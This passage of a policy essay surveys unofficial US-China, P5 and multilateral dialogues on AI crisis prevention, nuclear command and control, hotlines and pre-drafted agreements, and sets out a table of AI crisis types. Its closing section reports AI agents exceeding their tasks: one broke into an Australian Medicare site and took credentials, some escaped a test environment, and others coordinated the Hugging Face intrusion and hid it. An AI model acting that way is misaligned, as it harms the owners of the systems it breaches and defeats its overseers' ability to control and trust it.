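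The essays that CISS published in June 2026 are more directly about misreading. Xiao warns that governments may increasingly see system failures as hostile acts. Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a deliberately narrow channel that would help the two governments check whether an AI-related anomaly is real or faked and whether it is spreading, and would leave the question of blame for later. Dong worries that fake videos can cause a diplomatic crisis within hours, while proper forensic work takes days or weeks, and would like the two governments to consult for a few hours before they respond in public.

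Edelman shares this worry, and told Hass in June 2026 that the two countries could end up "sleepwalking" into a conflict. Edelman also argued that the dialogue depends on mutual interest rather than mutual trust, and that governments benefit because they can deny any connection with its ideas. The agreement between these American and Chinese authors is encouraging but may be weak evidence about their governments. Several of them have been talking to each other for years, and people who thought the dialogue pointless would probably have left.

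### Other bilateral dialogues

The other channels cover narrower subjects or have published less. INHR, a non-profit, works with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association on AI and biology. The two countries share an interest in this subject, since neither wants terrorists to use AI to design a pathogen.

Experts from the two countries also met unofficially in Thailand in May 2024, in the same week as the first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva. DefenseScoop (2024) described the Thailand meeting as part of a continuing series among people with close government ties. One of them was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre.

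The National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit, runs a dialogue on the digital economy with the China-US Green Fund. Its members are former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry. They publish recommendations in a consensus document, which is unusual in unofficial talks. The National Committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2024) covers the seventh round, in Washington, where the agenda included AI, semiconductors, electric and autonomous vehicles, and data transfers. Its *Consensus Agreement* (2025) reports that at the eighth round, in Beijing, the group also discussed how the two governments could communicate more about such issues. The dialogue is mostly economic diplomacy, but it matters for crises because export controls and chips keep coming up when the two governments talk about AI.

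Inter Mediate, a British conflict-mediation organisation, and the Grandview Institute, a Chinese think tank, hold a dialogue on strategic security. Their third meeting, in Beijing, covered nuclear deterrence, the effect of AI on nuclear security, and crisis prevention. According to CUSEF, the Hong Kong foundation that supported the meeting, the participants generally agreed that the two countries should keep talking about strategic stability and might extend the discussion to the P5. Support from Hong Kong could expose the American participants to the kind of suspicion Pugwash faced over Cyrus Eaton's money.

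In August 2026 the Asia Society, a New York non-profit, held a Track 1.5 meeting between the US and China, a format that lets serving officials hear ideas directly.

### What each side wants

Hass calls the official talks of May 2024 "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Unofficial talks can reveal such differences in advance, and the published papers already show several.

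Both sides are most comfortable discussing misuse by terrorists and criminals. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposes common safety guidelines so that criminals cannot switch to whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards. Under Chan's proposal, the two governments would also share information about people who had tried to misuse AI, and would have an emergency line in case someone staged an attack to look as if it came from the other country. Qi supports all this but adds that measures against misuse must not hold back legitimate development or widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

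Michael O'Hanlon, another American member, doubts that such cooperation would be enough. Laboratories and computers are much harder to monitor than nuclear sites, so he thinks it will work only if the major powers stop directing their technology at each other. He suggests that China and Taiwan find a political arrangement both can accept. Such an arrangement would help, but crisis planners have to prepare without waiting for one.

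American and Chinese authors differ more over military AI. Brookings' *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* suggests that Xi might seek official talks on military uses of AI to reduce the risk of miscalculation. Sun, writing in the CISS collection, wants the two governments to build on the principle that humans must control nuclear weapons and to avoid rushing into substantive military talks. Sun also thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic. Kahl asks for considerably more, including notice of exercises and exchanges on how each side tests its weapons.

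The Americans have also complained that they know less about Chinese policy than the Chinese know about theirs. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games for the dialogue, said in January 2025 that the United States had published policies on military AI and was still waiting for comparable documents from China. Qi points to China's position paper on military AI and its global governance initiative. Schneider's complaint still has some force, because those documents mostly set out principles for all states, whereas the American directive on autonomous weapons specifies which weapons need senior review before development and use.

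Export controls are the main Chinese grievance. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat. Xiao also criticises Beijing, which asks for technical rather than political talks but has published no clear agenda, so Americans set most of it. *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* expects Xi to seek limits on American efforts to hold back Chinese AI. Xiao makes a smaller request, that there be no new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a meeting. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* accepts that the governments need to settle how the talks relate to chip controls, and lists China's access to American models as another open question.

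Xiao cites the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face as an argument for cooperation because an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since anyone can use an open model without talking to its developers. The breach does show that a real incident can involve technology from both countries before either government has said anything.

The teams have also disagreed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most kinds of thinking. In January 2025 Lu Chuanying, a member of the Chinese team, doubted that current methods would lead to it. Dong thought that Chinese companies paid more attention to practical products, partly because their investors wanted quick returns. Xiao said that Chinese scientists were fiercely divided, and by September 2026 noted that the chief executive of DeepSeek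 and a co-founder of Z.ai, two leading Chinese AI companies, had begun to discuss AGI in public. The disagreement matters because people who think very capable AI is far off have less reason to prepare for losing control of it. Schneider argued that leaders' beliefs were what counted, since a leader who thinks a system is intelligent enough may let it make strategic decisions whether or not it is AGI.

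### Who is missing

Only some of the participants' names are public. The 2024 Chinese glossary lists a working group of 14 people, most of them from universities. Two are professors at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese armed forces, and two are retired senior colonels who worked at the National Defense University. Nobody on the list works for an AI company. The seven-member delegation that CISS took to Geneva in June 2026 had no company staff either, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Participates in International AI Conferences and Academic Exchanges in Geneva* (2026). It consisted of one former National Defense University professor and six scholars.

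The named Americans are mainly former officials and think-tank or university experts. Meserole comes closest to industry, having left Brookings to run the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. Someone in that job can explain the companies' concerns but does not run their systems. The named participants are only some of those involved. More than 40 people attended the Munich round, so engineers may have come to some meetings without being named. The National Committee's dialogue does include people from industry, but its subject is the digital economy.

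Serving officers are absent largely by design, since this is a Track II dialogue. The list does not show whether the two professors at the military university hold a rank, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Military views can also reach the talks indirectly. Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts Forum on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2026) describes a meeting in China between National Defense University experts and scholars from Tsinghua, Peking University and elsewhere. CISS also does research for Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry, so its members have a way to reach the government.

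The absence of company engineers is the bigger problem for crisis preparation, though no rule keeps them out. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" between those who understand advanced AI and those with the power to act. Experts on both sides may stay away for fear of causing trouble for their employers or making it harder to travel later. Without engineers, former officials can rehearse what one government should tell another, but they have to guess what a company would know in the first hours after an incident and how sure it would be. Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly, in a third country or online if necessary, to compare how each side tests its models and reports incidents.

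## Dialogues among three or more powers

An understanding between the United States and China would not cover every AI crisis, because the failing system might run in a third country or alarm another nuclear power. Several unofficial dialogues therefore include Russia, European states or America's Asian allies. Larger meetings can prepare for more kinds of crisis, but people tend to speak less freely in them, and it is harder to get everyone to attend.

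### Why two governments may not be enough

The computers involved in an incident may be in a third country. Chinese companies can rent advanced chips in overseas data centres, although the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If a Chinese company lost control of a model running in a Malaysian data centre, US and Chinese officials could agree on what to do, but they would need the Malaysian authorities to enter the building and cut the power. If those authorities had no part in the planning, they might refuse to act on a foreign government's word, or might wipe machines that investigators needed.

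Other nuclear powers matter because they watch each other's forces. If a faulty AI system led the United States to raise its nuclear alert level over China, Russian commanders might notice the change without knowing that it had nothing to do with them. Problems that start elsewhere can also disrupt some of the equipment that nuclear forces depend on. In the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024), experts from the P5 warned that interference with satellites or fibre-optic cables could affect early warning systems.

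Allies may act before either of the main governments is ready. In December 2024 the United Kingdom and the European Union jointly blamed Russia for a cyber threat, which Chatham House cites as an example of how powerful a political signal joint attribution can be. A similar statement about an AI incident, made while Washington was still asking Beijing what had happened, would make it harder for Beijing to admit to an accident. Chatham House also wants allied countries' AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for their governments, to form rapid-response teams, since these countries already trust each other and share intelligence. Such teams could probably reach an incident faster than any group that included Chinese experts, but officials in Beijing might see them as a coalition collecting evidence against China.

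### What each extra party costs

Every pair of governments in a meeting has its own disputes, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of governments. With n governments there are n(n-1)/2 pairs. (Each of the n governments can pair with n-1 others, and this counts every pair twice.)

Suppose that each pair has a 10% chance of a quarrel so serious that one of the two refuses to attend, and that these quarrels are independent.

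| Governments | Pairs | Chance that the full meeting goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 10 | 35% |

Real quarrels come in clusters. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it fell out with the United States, the United Kingdom and France at the same time. Larger meetings should therefore survive somewhat more often than the table suggests, but they will still break down more easily than smaller ones.

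Delegates are also less candid when more countries are present. An American who might tell a Chinese colleague about a near miss would think harder about doing so with Russian, French and British delegates listening. Promises of confidentiality are weaker too. If a remark leaks from a meeting of two delegations, the speaker has a good idea who leaked it, but in a meeting of five there are four suspects. Each delegation also has less time to speak. If six hours are shared equally, five delegations get 72 minutes each, while two would get three hours each.

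A third party can sometimes make a conversation easier, for example by asking a question that would sound like an accusation if it came from a rival. Organisers can also break a large meeting into pairs. Neither step helps if a government has refused to let its experts attend.

### Experts from the five nuclear powers

The most developed proposals on AI and NC3 have come from the Normandy P5 Initiative. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation, runs it jointly with the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank. The initiative takes its name from a peace manifesto that a group of Nobel laureates and other thinkers issued in Normandy in 2019. Between 2022 and 2024 it held four roundtables in Caen and Geneva and several online meetings, funded by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks.

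The experts met online on 24 June 2024 to discuss AI in nuclear systems, and they were pessimistic about formal limits. The P5 had not even agreed on a joint statement that humans would remain responsible for decisions to use nuclear weapons. All five had already said this individually or, for the three Western powers, jointly, so disagreement over the principle can't have been the main obstacle. The experts attributed their governments' caution to, among other things, confidentiality, competition, a belief that the technology was immature, and denial that there were any risks.

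They also thought that keeping "a human in the loop" would solve less than it seems to. A president might make the final decision based on a briefing that an aide had compiled with AI, and the aide might trust the system too much to question it. Better surveillance could cause trouble even if it worked perfectly. If a government believed AI had helped a rival locate all its nuclear weapons, it would have a reason to use them early in a crisis, before the rival could destroy them.

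The experts met again in Geneva on 5 and 6 December 2024. Participants included political leaders, military officials, strategic experts and AI specialists, according to the Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024). If any of the officials were still serving, this was closer to a Track 1.5 meeting. The recommendations, which appear in the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025), include a "Crisis Communication Mechanism" through which the five could quickly contact each other in case of "any doubt or malfunctioning of AI systems".

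The most useful part of this proposal is the word "doubt", which would let a government call while it was still unsure whether its own system had failed, as is likely in the first hours of an AI crisis. But the proposal is only one sentence long, and it leaves open who would make the call and whether a government that had a problem with one rival would have to tell all four. Telling all four would prevent the other three from drawing their own conclusions, but it would also reveal a weakness in the sender's nuclear forces to every other recognised nuclear power.

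The experts also recommended steps that officials could start with: adding AI terms to the P5's nuclear glossary, holding regular meetings of senior military leaders and diplomats on the subject, and writing joint guidelines against systems that might launch a pre-emptive strike because an algorithm had predicted an attack. They suggested giving the subject to a recently created group of experts within the P5 Process, the five governments' official talks on nuclear issues. That is a sensible route into government because the group already existed and only needed AI added to its agenda.

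Neither convener claimed that the experts had reached a consensus, and the two published accounts offer conflicting advice on the military use of neural networks, the kind of AI behind image recognition and chatbots. The Geneva summary lists among its key observations that neural networks should not be used in military systems at all. The Strategic Foresight Group would accept "probabilistic" AI for detecting threats, provided that human operators had another source of information to compare it with. An air force that uses a neural network to examine satellite images, as some already do, would violate the first rule but could comply with the second.

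The accounts also differ in tone on transparency. The Geneva summary calls it "critical" and says the five should discuss how they are bringing AI into their nuclear systems. The Strategic Foresight Group calls it ideal but hard to achieve, because meaningful transparency would need verification that does not look feasible soon. Its view is more realistic about what a nuclear power will reveal, and is a reason to prefer measures that work without inspections.

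### Dialogues with other combinations of countries

Tsinghua's CISS, which also takes part in the dialogue with Brookings, held four meetings with European experts in 2024 and 2025. Its partner was the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva. Attendees included scholars and people from technology companies and international organisations, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

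The participants worked through two scenarios. In the first, a military decision-support system misidentifies a civilian ship. The participants identified weak training data and automated decisions as dangers, along with the lack of standard procedures for agencies and countries to contact each other after such a mistake. The second scenario concerned AI-enabled weapons in a land war. The participants tried to distinguish the responsibility of those who design a system from that of those who operate it or oversee its use.

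From these discussions they developed a phased plan for confidence-building measures, the voluntary steps states take to reduce the risk of misreading each other. The two sides would prioritize technical problems such as bias and unreliability, and learn how their approaches to AI differ. They would also build up information exchanges so they could promptly tell each other about technical vulnerabilities and major security risks. A gradual approach makes sense for governments that distrust each other, because comparing test methods reveals less than reporting an accident. But a serious incident could easily happen before the two sides have arranged how to report it.

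The participants also recommended slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages to give people time to think, and inviting defence and foreign policy officials as observers. Including these officials would make the dialogue a Track 1.5 meeting and give it a better route to policymakers, though delegates might speak less freely.

Unlike China, Europe is not a single party. The European Union regulates AI, while national governments control their armed forces, and France and the United Kingdom have their own nuclear weapons. A Chinese official with an urgent message about a military AI system would have to decide which European government to contact.

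The International Dialogues on AI Safety, run by the American non-profit FAR.AI, rely on scientists more than on former officials. Participants have met in England (October 2023), Beijing (March 2024), Venice (September 2024) and Shanghai (July 2025). They have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Unlike most unofficial groups, they publish signed statements. In Beijing they proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice they called for agreements under which national AI safety authorities would report incidents and prepare contingency plans and "tripwires", which are agreed signs of danger that trigger a response.

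The Venice proposal is closer to crisis preparation than anything in most scientists' statements on AI risk. Agreement between famous Chinese and Western researchers also makes it harder for officials on either side to dismiss the danger as a foreign obsession. But the signatories were already worried about advanced AI, so their agreement is little evidence of what a defence ministry would accept.

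Pugwash also returned to the subject when it held a one-day consultation in Rome on 13 July 2026 with 20 specialists in computer science, physics, law and geopolitics, some of them from industry. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) lists their fields but not their nationalities, and the meeting seems to have been more a planning session than a dialogue between powers. The participants concluded that a person who formally approves an AI recommendation may have only "nominal" control. Real control requires enough time, an independent assessment and the authority to reject the recommendation.

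The participants' practical ideas are more specific than most. They include stronger authentication of orders, technical interlocks that physically or digitally block dangerous actions, agreements not to attack NC3 systems, and restrictions on silent software updates. An unannounced update can change how a warning system behaves, and even its operators may not realise why. Older arms control rarely had to consider this problem. The participants also found that AI companies often know little about nuclear weapons, while governments know little about how companies build their systems, so they especially valued having industry taking part.

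Two other dialogues are at an earlier stage, and both depend partly on grants of $250,000 described in Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*. Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii, is using its grant to launch talks between American, Chinese and Russian experts on nuclear weapons, grand strategy and catastrophic risks. Founders Pledge expects the talks to cover escalation and weaknesses in command and control, which could include AI.

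Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks* goes further and credits the charity's grants with having "restarted critical conversations" between the three countries. This is a funder's assessment of its own work, and it gives no dates or outcomes for the meetings. Bringing the three delegations together while Russia is at war in Ukraine would be an achievement, but it would be too early to say that this had influenced policy.

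The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, runs the other new dialogue, in which participants from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan discuss AI-designed pathogens, cyber threats, export controls and safety standards. The three Asian members make many of the chips and much of the equipment that advanced AI needs, yet they had no standing forum for discussing its risks. The dialogue could help allies avoid contradicting each other in the first hours of a crisis.

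China is not a member of the dialogue and would be difficult to add. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, objects to formats that treat Taiwan as a separate participant, and considers export controls hostile. The dialogue can prepare one side for a crisis, but someone else will have to take its ideas to China.

### Coordinating the dialogues

Now that there are more of these meetings, organisers often don't know what happened in other dialogues, and they keep inviting the same leading Chinese AI experts to discuss similar topics while other topics get no attention. Founders Pledge's *The National Academies' Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks* announces a grant for a forum intended to fix this.

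The Conclave would meet twice a year in Washington at the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which Congress chartered to advise the government. The academies' Committee on International Security and Arms Control, which has held talks with Soviet and Chinese scientists since the 1980s, would host. Organisers of unofficial American dialogues with China, Russia and India would attend, along with their main funders and officials from the State Department, the Defense Department, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the National Security Council. They would share recent developments without breaking each dialogue's confidentiality rules, then decide who should cover what.

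If the Conclave works, organisers could compare what they hear in their dialogues to catch disinformation, and an official who heard the same Chinese concern from three separate dialogues would have better reason to take it seriously. It would also spare officials from attending a dozen briefings.

However, a Chinese scientist who speaks openly to a small group of American colleagues may become less candid after learning that the organisers meet with the Pentagon twice a year. Removing names would only partly protect individuals, because on some subjects very few Chinese experts know enough to be the source. The Conclave is also an American arrangement. It can stop American organisers from duplicating each other's work, but they will not learn there what the China-Europe dialogue or the Normandy group has planned unless someone also invites the organisers of those dialogues.

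Inter Mediate, the British mediation group, is trying an alternative to large meetings. Its project connects pairs of countries whose nuclear rivalries overlap, such as the United States and China, China and India, or India and Pakistan. Founders Pledge gave $40,000 for the work. Each conversation can stay small, and ideas can pass from one to the next. A chain of five countries needs only four conversations, while a full meeting of five involves ten pairs. However, a message may change as it passes along the chain, and it would take too long to reach the other end in an emergency.

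### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first meeting between the heads of state of the United States, China and Russia together. The Chinese government published the full text of their declaration as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Three of its four points concern reform of the UN, supplies of refined fuel and the limits of the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

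The declaration by the United States, Russia and China does not mention AI, nuclear command and control or a crisis channel. The White House released the American version as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the three governments' versions differ mainly in the order in which they list the leaders and countries.

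Both missing subjects came up in the meeting. Xi proposed that the three countries set up mechanisms for crisis communication and prevention, and Putin offered to cooperate on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). The declaration included neither idea, perhaps because of disagreement or because the leaders wanted a very short text.

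The sentence on nuclear war is also an old one. Reagan used it in 1984, and the American and Soviet governments adopted it jointly in 1985. All five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022 in a longer statement, which Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear* reproduces in Spanish. Each government also said in that statement that it intended to strengthen its national measures against the unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons. Of the older promises, this comes closest to covering an AI malfunction, but the Shenzhen text does not repeat it. Russia invaded Ukraine less than two months after the 2022 statement, which shows how little such language can do to prevent a conflict.

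The promise of a nuclear dialogue that includes China is new. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) explains that Beijing had long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal was much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. The leaders set no date and made no commitments on arms control, and Putin conceded afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. Still, AI fits easily under "nuclear risks", so unofficial experts could propose an agenda item on it to the three governments before the official talks begin.

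AI got more attention when Trump and Xi met separately that day. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi had called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

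These accounts are compatible, but they leave the scope of the agreement unclear. In the same interview, Bessent spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a minor clash would break the first rule and might be allowed under the second.

### Which forum should come first

People who want to start with the United States and China can point to this record. By June 2024, the P5 had failed to agree that humans should make decisions on nuclear use. Five months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on human control without the other three. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Their November meeting produced more on AI than the summit with Putin did. The two countries build most of the world's leading models, and their governments can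 tell each other about an accident without waiting for anyone else.

The difficult part is widening the arrangement later. The history of nuclear hotlines is only moderately encouraging. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963, and Moscow had similar links with Paris and London within four years, but the American and Chinese presidents did not get one until the late 1990s. Governments may also resent an arrangement that two rivals made without them. The Shenzhen summit worried smaller countries for this reason, and Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, said that "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer".

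Starting with the P5 would bring Russia in early. The experts who met in June 2024 called the P5 Process the obvious place to discuss AI and NC3, because all five states face the same problem and already have a forum and a shared glossary. They thought the five governments could agree on a joint declaration on human responsibility if they kept the subject separate from their other disputes and their leaders gave strong direction.

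That condition is hard to meet during a war in Europe. The P5 are also not well suited to handling AI incidents that do not involve nuclear weapons, since France, Russia and the United Kingdom have less influence than the United States and China over how companies develop the most powerful models. A P5 arrangement would leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, whose nuclear forces could also misread an AI failure.

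The argument for involving the United Nations is that AI incidents can cross any border. The same experts thought all countries should take part in discussions on reducing nuclear risks from AI, in smaller or regional groups if necessary. The UN has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every member state can take part. Chatham House suggests that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents under its own authority, without first getting all the members to agree. With these protocols, a country that has a few large data centres but no part in the great powers' talks would at least know whom to contact.

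But Wilkinson and colleagues themselves doubt that the UN can move fast enough. They argue that it generally cannot override the political will of its members on technology, that it has too little technical expertise, and that spending cuts are making this worse. Its search for consensus tends to produce the lowest common denominator. (With 193 members, there are 18,528 pairs of governments.)

American opposition is another obstacle. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A reporting procedure is much more limited than regulation, but its supporters would have to persuade the White House of that.

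Other broad forums have had mixed results. The "Blueprint for Action" from a September 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul included the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, which the Geneva experts welcomed. About 60 countries endorsed the blueprint, but China did not.

On balance, the evidence favours starting with the United States and China, as the Brookings-Tsinghua organisers did in 2019. The two governments could reduce the main drawback by deciding at the outset when they would inform other countries, such as the country where a failing system is running, or Russia if nuclear forces had changed their alert level. At the same time, the P5 could work on common terms for AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and the UN office could keep a list of contacts in every member state.

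### Drafting agreements before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think that rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions and the power of private companies will probably block serious global agreements on AI until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. The chance to reach agreements would then be brief, so they want governments to prepare them beforehand.

Chatham House calls these "off-the-shelf" agreements and gives three requirements. Negotiators must settle the core in advance, including the main obligations, their wording and how states would carry them out. The rest must come in modules, so that governments can pick the parts that fit the crisis, whether it involves a pathogen or an autonomous weapon. Governments must also be ready to use existing bodies for monitoring and enforcement. Crossing an agreed red line would activate parts of the agreement.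 For example, evidence that someone had used AI to design a biological weapon could trigger a duty to report the threat.

The paper's main example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which committed countries to phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. An American-led draft had been ready for years before the politics changed, which allowed a faster agreement. The example supports the claim that drafts save time, but there was no emergency in 2016. The amendment was also part of the Montreal Protocol, a successful treaty that already had rules and funding, and AI has no such treaty to amend.

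Chernobyl is a better test because it was an actual disaster. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on reporting radiation releases that cross borders. They did not prevent the Soviet delay in April 1986, when Swedish monitors detected the radiation before Moscow announced anything, and they did little for people living downwind. In September, however, states adopted a binding convention on early notification that drew on the guidelines, so the advance drafting helped governments prepare for the next accident.

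Covid-19 is a harder case for the argument because governments did not cooperate despite having an agreed procedure. Chatham House presents the response as improvised and disjointed, and as a warning about poor preparation. But the binding International Health Regulations, which governments had revised in 2005, already required them to notify the World Health Organization of possible international emergencies.

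The proposal is also somewhat circular, because governments must agree on the main obligations to write the draft, but the paper's starting point is that they cannot agree. Chatham House answers that drafting is easier in quiet times because nobody has to commit to anything, and governments can put off questions of enforcement, sovereignty and who pays. This would produce a text sooner, but it would leave the most contentious questions for the week of the crisis, when officials have the least time to settle them. Chatham House accepts that whether any draft is used will depend on political will at the time.

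Even so, preparing the drafts would take little effort and could help in a crisis. Unofficial groups are well placed to write them because their members can test wording without binding a government. The drafts would be most useful if they covered some of the questions that Chatham House would postpone. For instance, a draft on failing AI systems in foreign data centres should specify who may order a shutdown and who pays for the damage if the order is mistaken.

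## The crises that planners consider

Planners can sort AI crises by their trigger, which largely determines who has the facts at first and how the event looks from abroad. Each of the seven types in the table starts in one country and alarms a rival.

| What starts it | What the first capital sees | What the rival capital sees | Likeliest misreading | Facts that would calm it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
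| AI agents enter another state's systems without orders | Nothing, until a company reports that its agents went beyond their task | Intruders on a sensitive network, using foreign servers | A cyberattack ordered by the state | The agents' task and logs, and other victims in friendly countries |
| A laboratory loses control of a model | Engineers who cannot stop the model or find all its copies | Data centres going offline, strange traffic and official silence | A weapons test with a cover story | Which systems are affected, and how to recognise and stop the copies |
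| An autonomous military system collides or fires | A lost signal and incomplete sensor records | Damage or deaths from the other side's weapon | A deliberate attack or a test of resolve | The system's last orders, and a halt to similar systems |
| AI makes an error in nuclear warning | An apparent attack, with minutes to decide | The other side's forces going on alert for no visible reason | Each side thinks the other is about to strike | Independent sensors that show no launch, and forces at normal readiness |
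| A non-state group uses AI in a biological or cyber attack | Little, except perhaps a suspicious customer account | An outbreak or failing infrastructure, with traces of a foreign AI model | An attack by proxy | The attackers' identity, and open help with the investigation |
| A convincing fabrication appears during a standoff | Its own leaders or ships doing things they never did | Shocking footage and an angry public | The event is real, or the rival government made the fake | Direct word from commanders, and original recordings |
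| A state fears that its rival is about to gain a decisive lead | A successful project that needs more protection | Secrecy, chip purchases and scientists who stop publishing | The rival is about to win, so it is now or never | What the system can and cannot do |

Some of these types of crisis have much more evidence than others. AI agents have broken into outside systems, and some escaped a laboratory's test environment to do so. An intelligence error made with AI nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Older technology has produced false nuclear warnings and mistaken firings, and people have posted false reports of naval clashes. A war over a decisive lead in AI and a mass-casualty attack by terrorists using AI remain conjecture.

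### Agents that enter other people's systems

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching the cost of skin medicines. The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI was training and testing but did not plan to release, and it lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model should have used published statistics. Instead, it got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes totals from Australia's public health insurance scheme, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

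News of the break-in took about 92 days to reach Australia's leaders. The break-in happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, in a review begun after its models breached Hugging Face. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for public security tips. Staff found the email the next afternoon. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety bodies heard nine days after the email.

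Governments can move urgent news much faster if they have prepared. In 1959 the United States set up CRITIC, a system for urgent warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025).

The account of what had happened also changed. In its first email, OpenAI said that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords or keys. Its public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's summary. Between the two, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had described the agents' contact with three other government websites as "entirely normal". The later statement said that agents had used an exposed access key at one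 of them and had tried and failed to get around access controls at another. Investigators often correct their early findings, but a rival government could easily take such corrections as evidence of lying.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on 23 September and complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose and respond to such incidents.

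Australia set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation with help from its signals intelligence agency, though Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government also told departments to review the security of outdated computer systems. The breach added urgency to the national AI laws that Albanese had already promised for early 2027 in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference*. In the United States, the earlier Hugging Face breach had prompted a bipartisan "AI Kill Switch Act", which would require AI companies to have a single point from which they could shut down their systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026).

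The Australian break-in was one of several. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents accessed outside systems, according to The Tribune's *In world's 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal*. Independent researchers whom OpenAI brought in to study the Hugging Face breach found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the intrusion on hidden message boards and tried to cover it up, according to The Nation's opinion piece *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. The cover-up matters for attribution because investigators normally treat concealment as a sign of intent. In another case, outside researchers said OpenAI's agents had uploaded malicious software to RubyGems, a code repository, while the company called the agents' actions "benign".

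Australia's case was about as easy as this type of crisis can be, because Australia is an American ally, the harm was small, and OpenAI identified itself as the source before Australian officials noticed anything. Between rivals, the victim would probably discover the intrusion first. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if agents got into sensitive infrastructure. Xiao Qian, of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, called that possibility "really terrifying" in Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026).

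### Loss of control at a laboratory

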